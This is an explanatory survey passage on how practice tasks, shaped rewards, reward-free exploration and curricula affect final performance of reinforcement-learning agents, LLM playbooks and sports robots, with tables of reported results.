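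The mix of starting positions can change a program's success rate substantially, even when the task and the program stay the same. In Opus's practice with the T-shaped block, 10 of 64 starts required turning the block by more than 90°, compared with 6 of 10 in the test. A hypothetical program that succeeds on 95% of easy starts and 30% of these harder ones would succeed about 85% of the time with the practice mix, and would have roughly a one-in-five chance of succeeding on ten attempts in a row. With the test mix, it would succeed only 56% of the time.

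The ten-success rule can also penalize thorough practice. GPT-6-astra, the third model, set up difficult positions, such as the T-shaped block turned by 180°. At least three of its streaks ended on the scored attempt that followed such a setup, and it never reached ten successes in a row. It still averaged 48% on the four tasks, compared with 40% for Opus, which had reached ten in a row twice.

Still, the six runs that reached a streak of ten averaged 67% in the test, compared with 38% for the six that ran out of time. This is weak evidence because there was only one run per model and task, but it suggests that practice results may help to tell stronger programs from weaker ones even when those results overstate how well all the programs will do. Wang and colleagues recommend setting up the test positions independently of the robot's resets, and not ending practice because of a streak on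 scenes the robot arranged itself.

### Choosing candidates by their practice scores

When a trainer is choosing among several candidates, practice scores only need to rank them correctly. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how well such rankings carry over to the match in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*. Their agents are language models that write down lessons after each batch of training tasks and read the resulting playbook at the start of every later task.

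In the worst case, a playbook lowered success by 69.6 points compared with no playbook. One harmful group of lessons instructed the model always to give an answer when it finished a task, although many tasks should end without one. With these lessons, the model wrongly gave an answer on 69% of such tasks, up from 37.5%. While writing the playbook, the model had tagged one of these lessons as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

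Pham and colleagues therefore tested lessons on a separate set of practice tasks. They sorted each playbook into eight groups of related lessons and, on every task, included each group with probability ½. The difference in success with and without a group gives its average effect. They kept the groups that helped, up to 40% of the playbook's length. Doing this for three playbooks gave seven candidates: three full playbooks, three shortened ones and no playbook. They then used a fresh round of practice to choose which candidate the agent would use in the match.

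Across three models, three sets of tasks and two systems for writing playbooks, this method raised average match success to 66.9%, compared with 55.5% with the full playbooks and 54.1% without a playbook.

The choice worked because practice and match scores ranked the candidates in much the same order. Pham and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.89 for ACE, a system that adds lessons without removing any. The method chose the best of the seven candidates in 6 of 11 settings.

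Practice helped less reliably when the practice tasks came from a different part of the benchmark than the test tasks, as in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that rewrites its whole playbook after each batch of tasks, two of the three models did worse with the chosen playbook than with none. One dropped from 19.8% to 15.3%, and the other from 70.6% to 63.5%.

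Pham and colleagues also proved a guarantee for their choice, but it covers only success on the practice tasks, not on match tasks that differ from them. With seven candidates and 171 practice episodes each, it allows the chosen candidate to be about 25 percentage points worse than the best. Like the simulation lemma with γ = 0.99, it allows for a much worse result than is typical.

Pham and colleagues tested whether using practice tasks that differed from the match tasks had hurt the results. They chose candidates on half of the match tasks and scored them on the other half. The method's average gain over no playbook rose by 2.2 points for Dynamic Cheatsheet and 0.4 points for ACE. The AppWorld settings that had scored below no playbook now matched it or came close.

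## Can an agent practice usefully without any match reward?

The office robot may need to start practicing before anyone has decided what its job will be. Its builders then have no match reward to shape and no match results to learn a practice reward from. But the robot can still drive around the office and observe where each action takes it. Researchers call this reward-free or unsupervised reinforcement learning. The agent practices in the environment where it will later be judged, and finds out the reward only after this practice.

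Without a match reward, the practice reward has to come from the agent's own experience. One approach rewards the agent for learning behaviors that are easy to tell apart. Another rewards it for spreading its time evenly over all the states it can reach.

### Learning distinguishable skills

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, which trains a single policy network to produce many behaviors, called skills. An extra input, z, selects the skill. Training repeats four steps.

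1. The program picks a skill z at random, with every skill equally likely, and uses it for a whole episode.
2. At each step, a second network, the discriminator, takes the current state s and estimates the probability q(z|s) that the agent is using skill z.
3. The agent receives a reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of picking z in the first place.
4. The program updates the policy to earn more of this reward, and updates the discriminator to make better estimates.

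With four skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the right skill a probability q of 1, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If it can't distinguish the skills, q is also 0.25 and the reward is zero. If q is only 0.05, the reward is about −1.61. Each skill therefore moves toward states that the others don't visit. One of the office robot's skills might end up in the kitchen and another by the stairs.

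This reward approximates the mutual information between skill and state, which measures how much the state reveals about the skill. The full objective is to maximize

H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S, Z),

where Z is the skill, S the state, A the action, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first two terms are the mutual information. The third favors skills that act as randomly as possible, which pushes them further apart, because a skill that moves at random near another one would stray into its states.

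The objective does not measure usefulness. If the third term is left out, two skills that each cover half of a square grid are optimal, and a left-right split is as good as a top-bottom one. In simulation, a running body called Half-Cheetah learned to run forward and backward at several speeds, but also to do flips and fall over. The four-legged Ant learned to jump and to walk in curves, but not to walk in a straight line.

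Eysenbach and colleagues picked the skill that earned the most match reward and trained it further for the match. On all three bodies they tested, this agent learned faster than one that started from scratch. They left the practice steps out of the comparison, assuming that practice takes negligible resources or serves many tasks, so the speedup is transfer in the weak sense.

They also trained a controller that chose a new skill every 100 steps so that Ant could visit five waypoints in order for a sparse reward. Results improved when the discriminator received only the position of Ant's center of mass, which restricts the skills to different ways of moving around. That restriction suits a navigation task, but the designer has to know something about the match to choose it.

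### Covering the states evenly

A skill can be easy to recognize without visiting many states, since sitting in its own corner is enough. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* instead optimizes coverage directly, with an algorithm called ROVER. Its objective uses the policy's occupancy, which is the share of discounted time the agent spends in each state:

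d(s) = (1 − γ)[P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …].

ROVER searches for the policy that minimizes the sum of d(s)² over all states, where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. If an agent spends 70% of its time in one of four rooms and 10% in each of the others, the sum is 0.52. Equal time in each room gives the lowest possible sum, 0.25. For N states, the squared distance between d and a perfectly even occupancy is this sum minus 1/N. Because 1/N is constant, minimizing the sum makes coverage as even as the environment allows, and the agent doesn't need to know N.

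When the agent sees images, almost no two states are identical, so ROVER counts similar states as partly the same. It minimizes the sum of k(s, s′)d(s)d(s′) over all pairs of states, where k measures how similar two states are and d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s. In each round, it collects experience, learns a representation of the states, and fits a model of how actions change them. It then uses the model to calculate d for a policy, and adjusts the policy to lower the sum.

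The model has no data on places the agent hasn't been, so it predicts a vector of zeros there. Zeros add nothing to the sum, which makes unexplored places look like perfect coverage. ROVER therefore assigns them to an imaginary sink state and adds a penalty of ε²m², where m is the share of time the agent would spend there. The larger ε is, the less readily the agent enters unexplored places. In a test that kept only the latest batch of experience, the policy without a sink went back and forth among the first few rooms. With the sink, it reached new rooms and kept visiting the old ones.

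Many other exploration rewards are given for novelty, which decreases as the agent explores. An agent may visit every room at some point in practice but finish with a policy that stays in one of them. That matters if the agent takes only its final policy into the match, but much less if it also keeps a record of everything it saw.

### How much exploration is enough for any reward?

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large such a record has to be. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and every episode lasts H steps. With high probability, their algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best return for any reward after roughly

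H⁵S²A/ε²

episodes of practice. The formula leaves out a constant, logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. The same record works for any number of rewards, even ones an adversary chooses after seeing earlier results.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and that the environment works the same way in the match as in practice. The agent also has to receive the reward function itself, so it can calculate what each recorded step would have earned.

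The algorithm first practices reaching each state at each step of an episode, with a reward of 1 for success. It then runs the resulting policies at random, records where each action leads, and estimates the transition probabilities. Once it has the match reward, it uses these estimates to plan.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent will never have good estimates for them. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it with probability less than ε/(2SH²). There are SH combinations of state and step, and reaching any one of them can add at most H to the return, so ignoring them lowers the expected return by at most ε/2. The simulation lemma does not exclude such states.

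They also proved that any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, whereas about SAH²/ε² are enough when the reward is known. Not knowing the reward therefore increases the number of episodes by a factor of S. This is because an adversary can choose a reward that exploits any error in the estimated probabilities, while an agent that knows the reward only has to estimate the average value of what comes next. The trash-carrying agent's corridor has at most 16 states (eight cells, with or without trash), so the increase there would be modest. In a task with a million states, it would be prohibitive unless the agent later faced about a million different rewards.

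A designer who can narrow down the possible rewards avoids most of this extra practice. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for N rewards whose bound replaces one factor of S with log N, which is about 4.6 for 100 rewards. Large state spaces can also be manageable if they have a simple structure. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a bound of about H⁵d²/ε² episodes when d numbers can describe how the environment responds, however many states there are.

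### Why skills cannot cover every reward

An agent that keeps only a set of skills can't plan for a new reward in this way. It can try each skill and use the best one, but the best policy for that reward may not be among them. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that skills that maximize mutual information have this limitation in general.

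They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies. With three states, all the points lie in a triangle. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's return is proportional to

d(s₁)r(s₁) + d(s₂)r(s₂) + d(s₃)r(s₃).

The points that policies can reach form a shape with flat sides. For every reward, a policy at some corner of this shape is best, and every corner is best for some reward. An agent would therefore need a skill at each corner to have a best policy for every possible reward.

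Skills that maximize mutual information lie at corners, but they must also be equally far from their average. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of d(s) log(d(s)/d̄(s)) over all states, where d is a skill's occupancy and d̄ is the average occupancy of the skills. The average has S − 1 free coordinates and the common distance is one more unknown, which makes S unknowns in total. Each skill adds an equation, so apart from special cases there can be at most S distinct skills, while there can be up to A^S corners. With 10 states and two actions, there are at most 10 skills and up to 1,024 corners. Giving the network more values of z only produces duplicates.

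The average of the skills is more useful than this suggests, because maximizing mutual information minimizes its distance to the farthest policy. Suppose an agent can spend its whole time in any one of three rooms. The average occupancy is one third per room, which is a distance of log 3, or 1.10, from each policy that stays in one room. Starting from one half, one quarter and one quarter would leave two of those policies at a distance of log 4, or 1.39.

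Eysenbach and colleagues turned this into a guarantee about learning in the match. The agent starts with some occupancy and moves to a new one, at a cost of

(best possible return − return of the new policy) + distance from the starting occupancy to the new one.

The agent picks the new policy that minimizes this cost, while an adversary picks the reward that maximizes it. Because the adversary can make rewards arbitrarily large, it can force the agent all the way to the best policy, so only the distance matters. The skills' average occupancy is the starting point with the lowest worst-case cost. The agent can get this occupancy by picking a skill at random, with the right odds, and running it.

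The guarantee unrealistically assumes that the agent can adjust its occupancy directly. A real agent adjusts network weights and has to find out how they affect which states it visits. The analysis also assumes the method can choose how often to use each skill, while DIAYN uses them all equally. And a builder who expects the agent to do ordinary office jobs has little reason to prepare it for the worst possible reward.

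### What reward-free practice has gained

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) made experiments easier to compare by testing eight methods with the same learning algorithm in *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. The benchmark has three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. Agents practiced with a body for 2 million steps without the match reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn each of four tasks, such as running or reaching a certain point. The methods included DIAYN, coverage rewards and curiosity rewards, which agents get for reaching states they can't yet predict. Over ten runs each, the methods made progress, but none solved the benchmark.

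Laskin and colleagues scaled the scores against those of an agent trained on the match reward for 2 million steps. On a single task, a practiced agent that equaled that agent's score would have used about as many steps in total. Across all four tasks, it would have used 2.4 million steps instead of 8 million.

A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal results from images. It also notes that the practice and match environments are almost identical, which makes it easier for an agent to reuse a model of how the environment works. URLB therefore mainly tests how well an agent adapts to a new reward.

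ROVER's experiments use sparse matches in small grids of connected rooms. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal and gets no hint of where the goal is. In a two-room grid, agents that started from ROVER's policy learned faster than those that started from scratch or from four other kinds of reward-free practice. In a five-room grid, learning from scratch became much slower as the goal moved farther away, while agents that had practiced with ROVER were barely affected.

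Another test measured how useful the practice data was. CQL, a program that learns from recordings and avoids actions the recordings don't support, trained on each method's data without entering the environment again. The table shows its average return over seven runs in the five-room grid, where −300 means it never reached the goal.

| Source of practice data | Goal in room 2 | Goal in room 4 | Goal in room 5 |
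|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions, SMM | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| APT, RND | −11 | −300 | −300 |
| CIC | −11 | −21 | −300 |
| ROVER | −11 | −21 | −26 |

CIC, a skill-based method, had also reached the distant rooms, but ROVER's data contained more repeated trips from the start through the corridors. With a different learning program, DDPG, CIC did better than ROVER on the farthest goal, averaging −143 compared with −222. Those averages would result from four successes in seven runs for CIC and two in seven for ROVER, so the difference could easily be luck.

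Practice also took few steps in these grids. ROVER needed about 7,800 steps to cover 95% of the five-room grid, while an agent that trained only on the match still averaged −221 on the farthest goal after 50,000 steps. Practice could therefore save steps overall even if the agent were given only that one goal.

The benefit largely disappeared when the match reward was based on distance to the goal. ROVER's practice then made no clear difference to an agent that received its state directly. It still helped an agent that saw images, probably because its network had already learned to interpret them. Coverage practice seems to replace the search for a reward, so it helps little when the reward is easy to find.

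Poorly chosen practice can be worse than random movement. In a U-shaped maze with continuous positions, random actions covered 76% of the cells. With images as input, ROVER's policy covered 81%, but the five other methods covered between 17% and 65%. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* limits its claims to simple environments with a few discrete actions.

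### Revising without feedback

All these agents practice without the match reward, but they still learn from the environment because each step shows them where an action leads. A language model that revises its own instructions without trying them out doesn't get this feedback. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model does this repeatedly. In the paper, a skill is a document, usually written by an expert, that explains how to do a type of task.

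In one study, six language models rewrote expert-written skills 30 times in a row, with instructions to identify problems and improve the text. The models did not attempt any tasks or receive any scores between rewrites. Each model then used its own rewritten skills on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in areas such as finance and software engineering. GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 39.9% to 26.7%, averaged over 16 runs of the whole benchmark. All six models did worse than with the original skills, and the first rewrite alone lowered their pass rates by 7.1 points on average.

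To find out why, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills of its own from a one-sentence description of the topic. They then split the expert's document into small items, such as list entries and blocks of code, and checked which ones also appeared in the model's versions. After 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten versions survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The models had gradually replaced the expert's knowledge with what they would have written without it.

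They then put the lost items back to see which mattered. The table shows average success rates for the six models on SkillsBench and on two sets of questions, one on logic and one on medical calculations.

| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After 30 rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Lost items restored: those in at least one of the model's own versions | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
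| Lost items restored: those in none of them | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| All lost items restored | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Without any skill, the models scored about 71% on LogicBench and 81.1% on MedCalc-Bench, so the rewritten skills had become useless or slightly harmful. Restoring the knowledge that only the expert had supplied recovered most of the loss on SkillsBench. In repeated runs, restoring that knowledge raised GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate by 10.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for restoring the other lost items.

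The amount of text doesn't explain the difference. When Guo and colleagues deleted equal numbers of words from the original skills, removing expert-only items lowered the scores of two of the models by 4.6 points on average, while removing other items raised them by 0.6.

Lost knowledge may be only part of the cause. In a customer-service test, GPT-6.1-Sol rewrote the rules of an airline and a shop, and its pass rate fell from 72.6% to 18.9%. Restoring the expert-only rules raised it only to 37.8%. Instructions that the model had added or changed may explain some of the remaining drop.

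GPT-5.6-Luna did have some outside information, because it could search the web while it rewrote. When Guo and colleagues turned off web search for the medical skills, its loss grew from 4.3 points to 7.0. This fits their explanation, since the model then had only the document and its own knowledge.

They also tried keeping the original text, marking the items that the model would not have written itself, and adding a note to follow those items closely. This raised SkillsBench scores by an average of 4.8 points, with gains for individual models ranging from 1.1 points (one task) to 12.6. Most of these gains are within the normal variation between runs, but all six models improved, which would happen about once in 64 times if the marks had no effect.

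## What have drills done for agents that play games and control robots?

Researchers usually have simulated wrestlers and soccer-playing robots practice standing, running or shooting first, rather than training them on wins and losses alone. Without practice, an agent may win too rarely to learn the match, or it may learn but take much longer. To tell which is true, researchers have to train a second agent without practice for the same total number of steps. Of the four older systems discussed here, only Google's soccer simulator comes with such a comparison.

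### A practice reward that fades

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to compete in pairs. In sumo, for example, each tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. A win gives a reward of 1,000, and a loss or a draw gives −1,000. One of the bodies is a humanoid with 17 motorized joints. If it moves at random, it falls over within a few steps, so an untrained humanoid has almost no chance of winning.

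The agents therefore start with a practice reward for basic skills such as standing and walking. At each step they receive

r = αs + (1 − α)R,

where s is the practice reward and R is the result of the match, which arrives only on the last step. In most of the games, α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or about 205 million steps. The practice reward typically lasts for 10–15% of training.

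Bansal and colleagues compared these agents with others that received both the practice reward and the match reward throughout training. The agents with the fading reward won clearly more often, both in sumo and in a penalty-kick game. With a permanent practice reward, the sumo agents learned only to stand and move toward the center of the ring. The kicker carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it, which made the ball easy to stop.

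The size of the practice reward helps explain this. A humanoid in the ring gets 5 points for every step it is upright, minus its distance from the center and some penalties for effort. With a discount factor of 0.995, standing at the center forever would be worth up to 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1,000, as much as winning immediately.

This is some of the best direct evidence for fading out a bonus that is not potential-based. It doesn't show that the agents needed practice, because both groups had it. Bansal and colleagues call the practice reward crucial, but they give no results for agents trained on wins and losses alone. They are probably right about the humanoid. The case is weaker for the four-legged Ant, because they note that even an Ant moving at random is a good opponent in a small ring. Two untrained Ants might therefore produce enough wins to learn from.

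Sumo training also helped an agent stay upright in wind, which it had never experienced. Under the weakest force, the sumo agent stayed up for an average of 372 steps, while an agent trained only to walk lasted 179. Under the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95.

### Points for moving the ball upfield

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simulator of eleven-a-side soccer. The agent controls one player at a time, with actions such as passing and shooting. The match reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. Since an untrained agent may need a long run of lucky actions to score, the paper also provides a shaped reward. It divides the opponent's half into ten zones by distance from the goal and gives 0.1 the first time the agent's team has the ball in each zone.

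This bonus avoids the fault that sent Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle around in circles. Each zone gives its reward only once per match, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth. When the team scores, it also collects the bonus for any zones it has not yet reached. The team therefore gets exactly 1 extra point in every match in which it scores, and apart from discounting, the bonus doesn't favor a slow build-up over a long shot.

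Kurach and colleagues trained three algorithms with and without the bonus, for the same number of steps and with five runs each. Two of them, PPO and IMPALA, are policy-gradient methods, and the third, Ape-X DQN, is a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks. The table shows the average goal difference against the simulator's own team, first with the match reward alone and then with the bonus added.

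| Algorithm and training steps | Easy opponent | Medium opponent | Hard opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million | 0.09 → 8.71 | −0.84 → 1.11 | −1.39 → −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 20 million | −0.01 → −1.00 | −0.89 → −1.86 | −1.38 → −2.24 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | 5.14 → 12.83 | −0.36 → 5.54 | −0.47 → 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | 8.16 → 7.06 | 2.01 → 2.18 | 0.27 → 1.20 |

Against the medium opponent, PPO narrowly lost without the bonus and won with it, as did IMPALA after 500 million steps. DQN beat the same opponent about as easily without the bonus as with it. Goals were therefore frequent enough to learn from, and the bonus probably only made PPO and IMPALA learn faster.

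After 20 million steps, IMPALA was doing worse with the bonus than without it, so a short experiment would have led to the opposite conclusion. The two versions also differed in their settings, because Kurach and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for each reward. The settings for IMPALA with the bonus encouraged random actions about 170 times as strongly as the settings without it, which may have worsened its early results.

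The simulator also includes 11 short, drill-like scenarios, such as shooting at an empty goal or attacking with three players against one defender and a goalkeeper. Kurach and colleagues trained separate agents on these scenarios and never moved those agents to the full game, so the scenarios did not serve as drills. Other researchers have used them as the match. For example, *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests its agents on three of them, with a reward only for goals.

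Kurach and colleagues tested a form of practice in one small experiment. They trained agent A against the medium opponent, which it then beat by 4.25 goals on average. They trained agent B only against a frozen copy of A. On average, B beat A by 11.93 goals but lost to the medium opponent by 0.27. Practice against A had taught B how to exploit A, but little that helped against the weaker medium opponent.

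### Drills before team play

DeepMind's simulated soccer players had a much harder body to control. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained teams of two humanoids, each of which has to set 56 joint positions about 33 times a second. Training had three stages. In the first, a network learned from an hour and 45 minutes of recorded human movement to turn a general intention into natural joint movements. In the second, agents learned four drills:

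- run after a moving target
- keep the ball close to a moving target
- score within three touches
- kick the ball to a fixed target within a few seconds

Matches came last. Since a match has no moving target to follow, Liu and colleagues first trained a copy of each drill policy that imitates the original without seeing the target. The players then learned to maximize

soccer rewards − λ × KL(π ‖ β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄),

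where π is the player's policy, μ₁ to μ₄ are the drill policies, and the weights β add up to 1. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the player's choice of actions and this mixture. A player that behaves exactly like one drill pays only a small penalty for ignoring the others. With equal weights, its penalty before multiplying by λ is at most log 4, or about 1.39.

Sixteen players trained at once, and periodically the weakest copied another player's network and continued with slightly altered settings. This process set λ and the weights automatically, and it also tuned the shaped rewards for moving toward the ball and for sending it toward the goal. It is a form of bilevel optimization, like the reward searches described earlier, and it scored each player by its results against the others.

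To find out what each part contributed, Liu and colleagues trained three separate groups of 16 players with each of four methods.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Drills and shaped rewards | Best results, similar in all three groups |
| Drills, rewards only for goals | Scored, but moved slowly and could not get up after a fall |
| Shaped rewards, no drills | Two groups rolled across the pitch; the third ran, but fell on the ball and hit it with its hands |
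| Drills, shaped rewards and extra rewards for teamwork | Good, but worse than without the extra rewards |

The players needed both the drills and the shaped rewards to play well. But when they were also rewarded for kicking toward a teammate and spreading out, the ball moved toward the goal about 30% more slowly.

The comparison doesn't quite give the methods equal amounts of training. The drills took 17.5 billion steps and the main run of matches took 80 billion, but the players without drills do not seem to have received the 17.5 billion steps as extra matches. More matches might have helped them, but they had settled on a way of moving that worked well enough to keep. Both groups had also learned to move from human recordings, so the test shows the value of the drills rather than of all the practice.

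After training, the players' movements still resembled the drills. They were usually most like the running drill, but as the players prepared to kick, their movements became less like it and more like the three drills that involve a ball.

### Getting up before playing

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) brought a similar approach to real robots in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robots are 51 cm tall and play one against one on a pitch 5 m long. In simulation, one policy learned to get up from the floor by following poses from a hand-written routine. Another learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately and stayed down.

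A single new policy then learned the whole game by playing against earlier copies of itself. At first, it imitated the scoring policy when the agent was upright and the get-up policy otherwise. The imitation faded out as the agent's expected return passed a set level, so the agent could improve on both skills.

Haarnoja and colleagues also trained agents without the two skills. With a reward only for goals, the agents rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. With the full shaped reward, which discouraged rolling by penalizing lying on the ground, the agents learned to get up and then stood still. They never learned to walk or score, even though moving toward the ball would have earned them reward.

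This is strong evidence that the skills did more than save time, but Haarnoja and colleagues don't report a comparison with equal training. Training the two skills took 2.24 billion steps and training on the full game took 0.9 billion, so practice made up about 71% of the total. A fair test would train an agent without the skills for all 3.14 billion steps.

In the scoring drill, an agent trained without the bonus for moving forward did not learn to score at all. Without the bonus for moving toward the ball, the agent learned more slowly at first but ended up slightly better. In the full game, however, leaving out that bonus led to slightly worse results.

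Practicing against old copies also worked well. Haarnoja and colleagues tested agents against six fixed opponents, and the agents trained by self-play did slightly better than agents given the same amount of training directly against those six. For Google's agent B, practice worked less well than training on the match, probably because it practiced against one opponent that never changed, while Haarnoja and colleagues drew opponents from a growing pool.

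All of this was practice for the real robots, which received the finished policy without further training. In a test, the real robot got up and scored within 10 seconds in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The transfer depended on varying the simulation, for example by changing the friction of the floor and pushing the robot at random. Agents trained without these disturbances fell over every one or two steps on the real robot.

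### Robot sports since 2025

Recent sports robots still learn in stages. A badminton robot has to run to the shuttlecock and swing at it, and learning one skill can interfere with learning the other. *Humanoid Whole-Body Badminton via an Annealed Reinforcement Learning Curriculum* (2025) therefore trains a single policy on footwork first, then precise swings, and finally the task itself. The method combines these drills with shaped rewards, which guide how the robot moves early in training and later focus on returning the shuttlecock.

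*Humanoid Badminton* (2026) also uses three stages, but its robot learns from a small, imperfect set of recorded human movements, because a reward for the task alone may produce jittery motion. The robot rallied with people and returned some shots while jumping. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) likewise builds a single policy on learned patterns of movement. Recordings of people now partly replace the hand-written rewards used in earlier drills.

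Table-tennis systems often separate hitting the ball from deciding where to hit it. According to *Diff-Muscle* (2026), Google DeepMind's robot arm has a high-level controller that chooses among separate policies for different strokes. *HITTER* (2025) combines a planner with a learned controller for a humanoid's whole body. Two of these humanoids kept up a game against each other without having trained together, but a person had to start each rally because neither could serve. *From Hitter to Player* (2026) also separates these two tasks and adds strategy for competitive play.

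The best results so far come from Ace, a table-tennis robot that has beaten professional players. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) reports that its policies were trained in simulation and then used directly in matches against people. After playing Ace, the Olympic silver medalist Miu Hirano judged that it would rank in the top 10 among women and about 50th among men. Simulated practice can therefore carry over to very demanding matches, but Ace's wins don't show whether separate drills are the best way to use a simulator.

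The popularity of staged training is weak evidence that the stages are necessary. A robot that learned footwork before swinging might have done just as well if trained in one long stage with a better reward.

### An easier task or a better reward?

A trainer can start an agent on an easier task, reshape the reward, or do both. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (He, Romero-Cano and colleagues, 2026) compared all three options on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it somewhere else.

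In the first option, the arm practiced reaching for a point. He and colleagues then copied only the first layer of the agent's critic, the network that estimates returns, to the new task and started everything else from random values. In the second option, the agent learned pick-and-place from scratch, with one reward for approaching the object, another for grasping it and a third for moving it toward the goal.

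The agents without these rewards could still learn from failed attempts because they used hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever position the object ended up in as if it had been the goal.

| Training method | Steps to 90% success, no obstacle | Steps to 70% success, with obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, from scratch | 700,000–750,000 | 1.0–1.3 million |
| Sparse reward, after practice at reaching | 650,000–700,000 | 1.5–1.6 million |
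| Reshaped reward, from scratch | 180,000–220,000 | 550,000–600,000 |
| Reshaped reward, after practice at reaching | 250,000–300,000 | 750,000–850,000 |

Reshaping the reward led to the fastest learning in both settings, and adding practice to it slowed learning. All four methods ended close to 100% success without an obstacle and leveled off at roughly 76–83% with one, so the reshaped reward saved a lot of time on a task that the arm could learn anyway. These results are approximate readings from learning curves averaged over three runs, so the small differences mean little.

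Practice at reaching worsened performance when there was an obstacle. He and colleagues suggest that the practice may have prepared the arm to approach from directions that the obstacle blocked, but they did not test this.

The researchers didn't try the reshaped reward on their other tasks, pushing and sliding an object, which they regard as having only one stage. Practice helped much more on those tasks, and it remains worthwhile after counting the practice steps, which their figures leave out.

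| Task | Practice | Steps on the task after practice | Total including practice | Steps from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, with obstacle (70% success) | Reaching | 100,000 | 120,000 | 500,000–700,000 |
| Slide, with obstacle (80% success) | Reaching, then pushing | 400,000–600,000 | 1.4–1.6 million | 2.2–2.6 million |
| Pick-and-place, no obstacle (90% success) | Reaching | 650,000–700,000 | 670,000–720,000 | 700,000–750,000 |

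Pushing is more like sliding than reaching is like grasping, which fits the pattern. Practicing the harder task first made little sense, because an agent that had spent a million steps on pick-and-place then learned to reach only about 2,000 steps sooner.

The agents kept only one layer of one network, so this is a narrow test of practice on an easier task. An agent that kept its whole policy might have gained more, or lost more when the obstacle appeared.

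### Starting close to success

A reverse curriculum makes a sparse reward easier to find without adding hints. The agent practices with the match's rules and reward but starts each episode close to the goal. Once it can succeed from there, it starts a little further back. Straka and colleagues did something similar when they began their Generals.io training with the two bases only 2–6 squares apart.

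Suppose a task takes 40 steps and an untrained agent has a one-in-two chance of picking the right action at each step. It would succeed about once in a trillion attempts from the normal starting point, but once in 16 if it started four steps before the end. After it has learned those four steps, it can start eight steps before the end, and its chance of reaching the steps it already knows is again one in 16. It can learn the whole task in ten such stages.

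*FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) used this approach on 14 simulated robot tasks, including stacking cubes and fitting a peg into a hole. The agent needs at least one recording of a successful attempt. It starts near the end of the recording, and after ten successes in a row from one point, it starts four steps earlier.

An agent that reaches the start of the recording has learned to succeed from only one starting position. A forward curriculum then widens the range, using 1,024 starting positions, half of them chosen to include many close to the recorded one. The agent practices most often from positions where it succeeds sometimes but less than 75% of the time, then from those where it always fails, and least often from those it has mastered. It also occasionally returns to positions it has not tried for a while.

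Gradually widening the range of practice situations can matter a great deal. In Bansal and colleagues' penalty-kick game, agents could not learn to kick when the positions of the ball and the players varied widely from the beginning. When the positions were fixed, agents learned to kick only from those positions. When the variation increased in small steps, they learned to kick from varied positions.

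With one recording per task, Choi and colleagues reached nearly 100% success on average within an hour, while three other methods did not. Two of those ran far fewer simulations in parallel, so they got much less experience in that hour. The third, FlashRLPD, is a better comparison because it used the same underlying learning algorithm, the same kind of fast simulator and the same recording, but no reverse curriculum. The hour includes all the practice, so practice gave better results on a nearly equal budget.

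The method did almost as well when the recording contained only the positions of the robot and the objects, without the robot's actions. The choice of learning algorithm mattered much more. The same curriculum failed completely with PPO, even though PPO had benefited more than Ape-X DQN from the bonus in Google's soccer simulator.

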